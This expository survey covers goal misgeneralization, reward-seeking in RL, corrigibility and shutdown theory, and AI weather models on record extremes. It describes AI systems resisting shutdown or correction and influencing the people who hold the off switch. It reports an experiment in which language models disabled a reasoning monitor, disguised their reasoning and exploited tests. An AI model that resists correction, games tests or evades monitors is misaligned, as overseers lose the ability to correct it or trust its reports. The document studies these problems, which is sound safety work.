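$$G(\pi;\text{training}) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\pi;\text{use}) > \beta C.$$

In words, the policy is good enough for training to stop at it, and it can do badly afterwards.

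The proof constructs such a policy. The mouse goes for the corner in every maze, and when several routes there are equally good, it chooses one that misses the cheese by enough to lose more than $C$. In training, it loses nothing on ordinary mazes. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing maze, because scores run from 0 to 1, and these mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In use, it loses more than $C$ on each of a share $\beta$ of the mazes, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

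Suppose that 5 training mazes in 1,000 have the cheese away from the corner ($\alpha = 0.005$) and that training ends within 0.01 of the best score ($\varepsilon = 0.01$). The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.005 in training, half of what the tolerance allows. Now let nine mazes in ten be distinguishing ($\beta = 0.9$), each with a possible loss of more than 0.8 ($C = 0.8$). The loss in use is more than

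$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

If the best achievable average were 0.95 both times, the developer would see a score of at least 0.945 in training, and the operator would then get less than 0.23.

A smaller tolerance helps only up to a point. If $\alpha$ is zero, $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ holds even when $\varepsilon$ is zero, so a flawless optimiser with unlimited computing power could still return the corner-seeking mouse, because going to the corner would not hurt the mouse's performance in any training maze.

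Raising $\alpha$ does more, because if training permits an average loss of $\varepsilon$, the average loss on distinguishing cases can be at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same tolerance, that limit is 0.1, and the loss in use can't exceed $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. This assumes that the distinguishing cases in use are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in training. If they differ, the loss can exceed the bound. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese in the other three corners may still miss it in the middle.

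### Training against the worst case

Theorem 2 concerns a method that doesn't fix the mix of cases beforehand. An adversary, usually another algorithm, looks for the mix on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy then trains on that mix. The aim is to find the policy whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ ranges over all possible mixes of the available cases. The name for this is *minimax expected regret*. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and it can go on doing so until the mouse follows the cheese.

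By the theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score in use, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. An agent that can see the whole maze could act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training that gets within 0.01 of the minimum therefore leaves a regret of at most 0.01 on the worst mix. The adversary could have chosen the mix in use, so regret there is also at most 0.01, compared with more than 0.72 in the earlier example.

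It matters that the adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores. An adversary looking for low scores could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from mazes in which every policy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to raise the lowest score can leave the wrong goal in place when even the best possible score is low in some cases. Regret is zero when every policy fails, so an adversary looking for high regret picks cases in which a better policy would have done better.

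The guarantee weakens gradually as its conditions fail. If the adversary finds a mix that is only close to the worst, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent can't see everything that matters, such as which way the cheese lies behind a wall, some regret is unavoidable and the bound has to include it. The same $\varepsilon$ is also much harder to achieve here than in Theorem 1. An agent within 0.01 of the best on average can still fail completely in one maze out of a hundred, which a worst-case bound of 0.01 rules out.

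### Both methods in small grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of simulated maze to see whether practical algorithms behave like the ideal ones. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training mazes of this kind had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still tried to collect every key wasted time.

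They varied $\alpha$ from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also ran zero and one for comparison. They then tested every agent on distinguishing mazes, so $\beta$ was close to one.

Agents trained on a fixed mix pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing cases were surprisingly common. The share of these cases, $\alpha$, had to reach about 10% in the corner world and the keys world. In the dish world about 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered the requirement only slightly. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well on ordinary mazes and earned high proxy scores on the distinguishing ones, which indicates that they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

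The simpler regret-based method keeps a store of mazes on which the agent has recently shown high regret and trains on them again. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored mazes to produce similar ones. Both need to know the best achievable score in each maze. The researchers tried an exact calculation, which is possible in a small maze, and a practical estimate, the highest score the agent had ever reached there.

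In the corner world, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese at $\alpha = 1\%$, a tenth of the share the fixed mix needed, and some did so at smaller shares. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

With the practical estimate, though, ACCEL did worse in the keys world than plain training on the fixed mix. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes there, so an agent seldom gets a high score by luck. Its estimated regret is too low because the highest score it has reached is well below the best achievable one, and the adversary therefore passes over the mazes most needed for training. ACCEL's flexibility seems to have made this worse, since the simpler method suffered less from the same estimate. Crises may pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nobody can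 calculate the best achievable handling of a city-wide power cut, and if a system has never handled one well, an estimate based on its past performance will understate its regret.

Every method also had trouble when there were no distinguishing cases. The adversary in the simpler method can only replay mazes that have already turned up. ACCEL could succeed even at $\alpha = 0$, but only in a version whose random edits could move the cheese out of the corner, an ability someone had to build into the editor.

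### What the designers have to supply

Neither theorem requires the designers to know what the proxy goal is. This is an advantage because a developer who knew that the taxi might be learning to wait for green could add dark junctions to its training without using an adversary. When the developer doesn't know about the mistake, the adversary still finds the damaging cases by their regret.

Theorem 2 covers any change in the mix of available cases but gives no assurance about cases outside that set, so training has to be able to produce the rare ones. If the signals in a taxi simulator can be red, amber or green but never dark, the adversary cannot find a dark one, however long it searches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators, and to models that generate artificial environments, as ways to cover a very wide range of situations. That seems reasonable for traffic lights, which a programmer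 can switch off with one line of code. It is less reasonable for emergencies that combine many unusual things, such as a power cut with an overloaded phone network and crowds in the road. Where designers can produce only ordinary cases before release, the researchers suggest turning to other assumptions, for example that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

The designers also have to reward the distinguishing cases correctly. This is trivial in the mazes, since cheese is worth one point wherever it lies. In real systems, a reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare cases, because designers write it with ordinary cases in mind. Suppose the taxi's reward includes a penalty for entering any junction without a green light. At a dark junction, the car that waits forever has the *lowest* regret under that reward, so the adversary will choose dark junctions most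 often for cars that cross. Worst-case training would then teach the mistake more thoroughly than averaging, which would give dark junctions almost no weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to find methods that treat the intended goal as uncertain in such cases.

### From possible to likely

Theorem 1 establishes that training might stop at a policy with the wrong goal. It might also stop at the policy that finds the cheese in every maze, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of either outcome. It leaves out *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score equally well. The experiments suggest that this bias can have a large effect. Training on a fixed mix needed about ten times as many distinguishing cases to overcome the corner as to overcome the dish, although the theorem applies equally to both.

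Part of the bias comes from features that are easy to notice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that these salient features drive how agents generalise. Another part may come from the approach the model favoured before training. Simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show that when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training can amplify whichever one the model already favoured. Each success makes the same approach more likely next time, so the more common approach is reinforced more often.

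In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition to quantify such pressures. It is a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training pipelines and models. One of its predictions is that if training environments become more varied while the amount of computing stays fixed, strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, gain an advantage.

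*Reward-seeking* here means that a model reasons about what will earn it a high score and acts on that reasoning. A model can earn high scores without doing this. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in training and have no representation of reward.

To see why variety might matter, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If the developer divides them evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 attempts in which to develop, compared with 10 if there are 1,000 environments. A habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader checks, can develop over all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

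### The race between habits

The blog post *Physics of RL* works through this argument in an earlier and simpler model. It resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of a trait in a population. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be its average scores with and without such reasoning. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

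The habit spreads as long as it has an advantage, slowly when it is very rare and fastest when $p$ is one half. With a constant advantage of 0.2, it takes about 23 units of time to grow from 1% of attempts to 50%. If it starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, it takes about 46 units, only twice as long. If the advantage lasted, starting out rare would do little to keep the habit from spreading.

In the post's model, the advantage of reasoning about reward can disappear. An AI can eventually reach full marks with or without such reasoning, and it improves faster at whichever approach it uses more often. An AI that rarely thinks about the grader gets nearly all its practice at working without doing so, and it may become so good at this that reasoning about reward no longer raises its score. Additional environments change the outcome if the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill that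 goes with it carry over between them. The rarer the habit is at first, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

This result holds only if reward-seeking gives better scores on average at the outset and transfers no worse than ordinary skills do. The post calls its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for a model that also thinks about reward. One reader objected that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking, so variety should favour plain competence too. Another thought it quite plausible that narrower motives make the best strategies easier to learn. Both objections seem right to me as limits on the model, and they leave the size of the effect open.

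Some evidence from a commercial system suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more inclined to do what the grader would reward. This fits the general argument that a model that tries to please its grader scores well under almost any reward. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the versions all came from the same run and differed in how long they had trained.

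If the prediction is right, it complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. More varied training tends to include more situations where the cheese is not in the corner, which discourages the agent from going to the corner. But the proxy goal "whatever the grader rewards" never conflicts with the training reward, because the grader's score is that reward. Its regret, as training measures it, is always zero, so even a perfect adversary would find nothing to correct.

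Suppose a model writes handover notes for a hospital, and its grader checks only whether every field is filled in. As long as lab results arrive on time, a model whose objective is to inform the next doctor and a model whose objective is a high score may write identical notes. The hospital may not find out which it has until the lab's computers go down. Then the first model leaves the potassium level blank and explains why, while the second may enter a plausible number. Not every reward-seeking model would do this. *Physics of RL* allows that one might behave perfectly well in new situations, for example by working out what a good grader would reward if there were one.

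## Theory of when a system should wait for human correction

Training can leave a system with the wrong objective, and tests may not reveal it, so people need to be able to correct the system once it is in use. A system that accepts such correction is called *corrigible*. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such a system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself, and to correct any systems it builds.

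The theory concerns systems that can plan around their off switch, unlike simple programs, which cannot avoid being switched off. Saying that such a system "prefers" an outcome means only that the outcome has a higher expected score under the system's goal.

### Why a fixed goal resists change

A hypothetical delivery robot scores a point for every parcel it leaves on a doorstep. Its operator realises that only parcels handed to a customer should count, and plans to change the goal. The robot predicts that it will leave 100 parcels on doorsteps this week if its goal stays the same and 10 if the operator changes it. Under its current goal, the robot would score 90 fewer points after the change, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent the change. Telling the robot what the operator wanted doesn't help, because its current goal gives no points for doing what the operator wanted.

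Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for resistance would make a system accept correction. A system with a reason to mislead its programmers would still look for ways to do so that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a goal that gives the system no reason to resist.

### Utility indifference

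Their main candidate came from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a hypothetical guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to what the guard does.

Let $U_N$ be the system's score for its normal task and $U_S$ its score for shutting down safely. The combined goal is

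$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

where the compensation $f$ is the normal score the system expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. If a system expects 50 points from carrying on and 1 from shutting down, $f$ is 49, and it expects 50 either way. Without the right compensation, it would have a reason to interfere. A shutdown worth only 1 point would be worth preventing. A shutdown worth 80 would be worth causing, perhaps by doing something alarming enough to make the programmers press the button.

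Soares and colleagues proved that a system with this goal shuts down when somebody presses the button and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. They also found two serious faults. One is that the system has no reason to make sure the things it creates can be shut down. If it writes software for heavy building machinery, and software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly more effort, it will leave the button out, because the compensation makes up for whatever the system loses in a shutdown, including the loss from machinery that keeps running.

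The other fault is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The system could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The compensation raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the system builds the arm. In a real emergency, a system with this goal could gain by arranging its own shutdown whenever things went badly, which may be when people need it most.

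In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later constructed a safety layer that gives the system a reason to protect the layer's key elements. The proof covers "non-hostile universes", in which no outside force is strong enough to break the safety features.

### The off-switch game

Indifference removes a system's reason to resist correction but gives it no reason to want a person's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that uncertainty can provide one. In its one-round game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

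1. The robot has an action in mind, worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait.
2. If it waits, the person, who knows $U$, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. The person and the robot receive the same score, $U$ if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Take an action that is worth +8 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

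$$0.6 \times 8 - 0.4 \times 10 = 0.8$$

on average. An informed person would allow the action only when it is good, so asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 0 = 4.8.$$

Asking therefore gains 4.0 over acting, the robot's best alternative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, the gain from asking is the smaller of two amounts: the expected good from the cases where the action helps (here 4.8) and the expected harm from the cases where it hurts (here 4.0). Neither amount can be negative, so asking never makes the robot worse off, and it makes the robot strictly better off whenever the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case.

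This depends on the person's choice giving the robot information about $U$. If the robot regarded the off switch as a random event, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 0.8, and the robot would never prefer it. A robot that is certain of $U$, like the delivery robot with the fixed goal, has nothing to learn by asking, so even the slightest chance of a mistaken answer makes it bypass the person.

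### When waiting is costly

The original game has no clock. As an invented extension, let each minute of waiting cost 1, whatever the answer turns out to be. Asking is then worth $4.8 - t$ if the answer takes $t$ minutes, and it beats acting at once only if

$$4.8 - t > 0.8, \quad\text{or}\quad t < 4.$$

The longest worthwhile wait for human correction is the gain from asking divided by the loss from each minute of delay. If the gain is 4 and the loss is 1 per minute, the limit is 4 minutes. If a crisis raises the loss to 10 per minute, the limit falls to 24 seconds. Whether people can answer that fast needs to be measured.

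*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related delay, in which the person responds to a request one round late. Asking can be worthwhile only if its cost is less than the harm that one round of oversight avoids minus the cost of that oversight, with the difference discounted for the delay. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that automated overseers may need permission to stop AI agents when people are too slow to respond. It also proposes procedures for safely resuming work if the interruption proves unwarranted.

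Stopping can also do harm, and not only when a robotaxi halts in a junction. Soares and colleagues point out that cutting off control of heavy machinery could endanger people nearby. Let stopping cost 6. The informed person still stops the harmful action, because −6 is better than −10, but asking is now worth only

$$0.6 \times 8 - 0.4 \times 6 = 2.4.$$

The gain over acting falls from 4.0 to 1.6. If stopping caused a loss of 10 or more, the person's answer could never improve the result. A good safe default state therefore also keeps asking worthwhile for longer.

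People make mistakes, especially under pressure. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever way the right answer goes. With a harmless stop, the gain from asking becomes $4.0 - 8.8e$. With a stop that costs 6, it becomes $1.6 - 10e$. At a cost of 1 a minute, these are the longest delays for which asking still pays:

| | Person never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
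|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is harmless | 4.0 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Stopping costs 6 | 1.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Asking never pays |

Each problem makes the others worse. A person who errs 20% of the time is well worth consulting when stopping is harmless, but not when stopping carries a penalty of 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes differently. In their version, the person allows an action with probability

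$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 4$, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 8 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 44% of the time. People in this model err mostly when little is at stake. That is reasonable for everyday choices, but in an emergency the largest stakes may come with the least time to think. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the restriction by solving the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

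Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot with a faulty picture of the world might treat a competent operator like the toddler.

### What if the system's model is wrong?

The probabilities in the off-switch game are the robot's own estimates. A system's confidence often stays high on unfamiliar inputs, so these estimates are least reliable in unusual situations. If the robot in the example wrongly put the chance of a good result at 95% instead of 60%, it would estimate the gain from asking at $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. If each minute of waiting reduced the payoff by 1, the robot would wait up to 30 seconds for an answer that was worth waiting up to 4 minutes for.

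*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can entirely remove a robot's incentive to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes the −50 look like +54.

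The error and the harmful case coincide in 5% of games. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, which adds an average loss of $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$ across all games. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative however well the person plays. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot computes that carrying on is worth 54.

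Hard-wiring the robot to obey helps. The person orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys, which has an expected value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, it will take that route and the loss will occur again.

Defenders of the off-switch result can reply that the theorem is still correct where its assumptions hold, and that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed wrong models as a subject for future work. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for when the other assurances have failed, so it shouldn't depend on them. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system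 is feasible but doesn't construct one.

A system can also be uncertain about how to achieve a mistaken goal without being uncertain about the goal itself. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that must maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure what produces it. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to stop it drugging people.

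Observing people better doesn't necessarily reveal their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal, a system that watches someone take such an action may never be certain which goal they have. A driver who stops at red lights every day could be trying to cross junctions safely or simply to obey the lights.

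Two further limits concern information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a robot that shares the person's goals may have reason to resist shutdown when each side knows something the other doesn't.

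Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that researchers have overstated the difficulty of shutting systems down. A prominent theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that expects to do better by staying on will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. For a system that cares at all about what people want, an urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and disobeying the request itself makes the outcome worse. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to.

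The argument is persuasive for a system that has learned some concern for people's wishes, and Thorstad is right that the opposite assumption needs defending. But a system that has learned a proxy goal may have no such concern. Thorstad also limits the argument to existential catastrophes, and a request to stop a taxi at a junction is much weaker evidence of disaster.

### Interruptions that don't distort learning

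A system that keeps learning under human supervision may learn to avoid being stopped, even if it never reasons about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work then yields an average reward of about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

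*Safe interruptibility* means that, however often people interrupt the system, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a system has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. After each step, two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimate of an action's value towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

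Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $Q$ is the estimated value of an action there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best available next action, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going outside. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action that came next, which may be the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by replacing $a'$ with an action drawn from the robot's own policy.

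The guarantee holds only in the long run, and only if the robot still gets enough uninterrupted practice to explore. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents that learn together.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a recipe for turning almost any goal into one that accepts changes. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, at the risk of receiving a shutdown request on the way, or make a detour to disable the requests. The recipe first lets the robot refuse requests at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. It then scores each action as though the robot had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if the robot in fact accepts:

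$$\text{new reward} = Q(\text{action, refusing}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if it accepts,}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses.}\end{cases}$$

In an example with invented numbers, going straight and refusing might be worth 10 under the original goal, the detour 8, and going straight but accepting 6. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting becomes worth 10.1, more than any other option. The robot receives this reward as soon as it chooses each action and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before a request arrives. In a small grid world, robots trained this way usually behaved as intended, while robots trained by standard methods almost never did.

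*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal. The model would aim to empower a designated person to understand, guide and correct it, and would do other tasks because that person asked. It would seek advice before making irreversible or ambiguous decisions.

Potham and Harms give an example of how such a model might act when nobody has answered. The model finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the person, because somebody who left the door open on purpose can easily reopen it, while spoiled food can't be recovered. Choosing the action that is easier to reverse is a useful rule for emergencies, although a robotaxi in a junction may have no easily reversible option. Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself, since a model with this goal would try to get better at serving it. Their paper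 sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a system's values in strict order: deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task reward. No gain in a lower value can make up for a loss in a higher one. The paper proves that such a system is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game, and bounds the probability of a violation over longer periods. The guarantee requires the system to have learned each value accurately. That depends on how well the training data cover the situations that matter, so rare emergencies are a weak point for this approach too.

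Thornley proposes training systems to have no preference between a longer and a shorter period of operation. Such systems reached nearly the best possible scores in grid worlds, but Thorstad objects that the scoring ignores what a system loses by choosing a shorter run, because it compares the system only with the best performance possible in the same length of time. If a system can collect 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one, and picks between them at random, it averages 5 coins and still gets the maximum score.

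Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, analyses the incentive instead of proposing a design, and treats human override as a separate cost that applies to almost any goal. If people override the system with probability $v$, and an override loses it $L$ on average, its expected success falls by

$$d = vL.$$

With a 5% chance of an override that would lose the system 80 points, $d$ is 4, and the system has a reason to give up as many as 4 points to eliminate that chance. This assumes the system regards its goal as settled and expects no benefit from oversight. If it expects overseers to catch its mistakes, $d$ can become negative, and the system gains from keeping the overseers. In the example of +8 and −10, the informed person's veto is worth 4.0 to the robot.

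Clark also argues that a goal of promoting human welfare wouldn't by itself protect the veto. A system with that goal has no reason to harm the public, but it may have a reason to influence the few people who hold the off switch. Influencing them conflicts with the goal only if the goal treats people's control over their own affairs as part of their welfare.

### Accepting a stop with the same objective

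Hudson's experiment with language models shows that a system can stop resisting shutdown without its objective being corrected. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Instructions to pursue the transformed goal cut this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but the models still tried to cheat 92% of the time.

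Safe interruptibility is meant to leave the robot's objective unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, and they want interruptions not to affect what the robot learns. If the reward is wrong, the robot will resume pursuing it competently after every interruption.

Stopping a system also doesn't show it what was wrong. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a refusal only that the proposed action was worse than switching off. If a doctor blocks a drug order proposed by a hospital system, the system could conclude that the dose was too high, that the patient was allergic or that the doctor wanted to wait for a test. Each conclusion implies a different choice for the next patient.

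More detailed corrections can also fail. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six language models by having users add to, revise or withdraw part of a request halfway through a task. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, undoing changes it has already made.

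Experiments are needed to measure how well retraining corrects an objective. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning new values differs from learning new facts because the system already has values, which can affect how willingly it learns and whether it tries to manipulate the process.

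## Forecasts of record-breaking weather as a test on unseen extremes

Weather forecasting lets researchers test, rather than only theorize about, how an AI system might fail in situations absent from its training data, because many such situations have already happened and been measured. Researchers can take a model whose training data end in a known year, use it to forecast the temperature on a later day, and compare the forecast with the recorded temperature. If that day broke the local record, its temperature was outside the range that place had experienced during the training period. A weather model only predicts and takes no actions, so these tests can reveal capability failures but provide little evidence about wrong goals.

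Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, typically six, from its current state. To forecast several days ahead, a model repeatedly applies this step to its own output. A physics-based model instead solves the equations of atmospheric motion, which apply equally to record-breaking weather.

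### A quarter of a million broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land into grid cells and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind recorded in each cell for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They listed every 2020 value in ERA5 that broke one of these records. The list has 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of them.

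The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days, the AI models mostly did better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

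Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They expected newer AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because those models train on the same historical data.

### Forecasting the average of possible futures

Critics point to a different cause. Developers often train models like these three to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 43 °C. A forecast of $f$ has an expected squared error of

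$$0.8\,(f-38)^2 + 0.2\,(f-43)^2,$$

which is 5 at 38 °C, 20 at 43 °C, and lowest, at 4, when $f$ is 39 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, the model does not forecast a record, even though there is a one-in-five chance of one. It would give the same answer if it understood the weather perfectly. This is closer to goal misspecification than to incompetence, because training asked for the average and the public needed a warning.

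HRES simulates one possible future, which can include the 43 °C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing this single simulation with an average confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

If averaging is the cause, forecasts should contain fewer extremes at longer lead times, as the possible outcomes diverge. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, where ERA5 contained 2,676 wind records. Some models followed the expected pattern, including FuXi, which forecast 1,096 records two days ahead and only 38 ten days ahead. HRES forecast more than 4,400 at both lead times. But Pangu-Weather's count hardly changed, so averaging doesn't fully explain the results.

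An averaged forecast can still be useful. In the example, a forecaster who knows how the model works can read 39 °C as a sign that a record is possible. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated AI and physics-based forecasts in the same way and found that the AI forecasts then had more potential to predict extremes accurately in most cases.

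### Judging only the days that broke records

The choice of days matters too. In the example, the perfect average forecast is 1 degree too high on four days in five and 4 degrees too low on the fifth, so its errors cancel. If a researcher keeps only the record days, the same forecast looks 4 degrees too low every time. Van Velthoven and colleagues write this in general form. If $Z$ is the outcome, $\mu$ its average given everything the forecaster knows, and $u$ the threshold for inclusion, the expected error on the selected days is

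$$\mu - E[Z \mid Z > u] < 0.$$

Raising the threshold $u$ removes the mildest of the selected days, so the average shortfall can only grow or stay the same. If the 20% chance of 43 °C is split into a 10% chance of 41 °C and a 10% chance of 45 °C, the average temperature is still 39 °C, but the shortfall averages 4 degrees on days above 40 °C and 6 degrees on days above 42 °C. Errors that grow with the margin therefore don't prove that a model has a cap.

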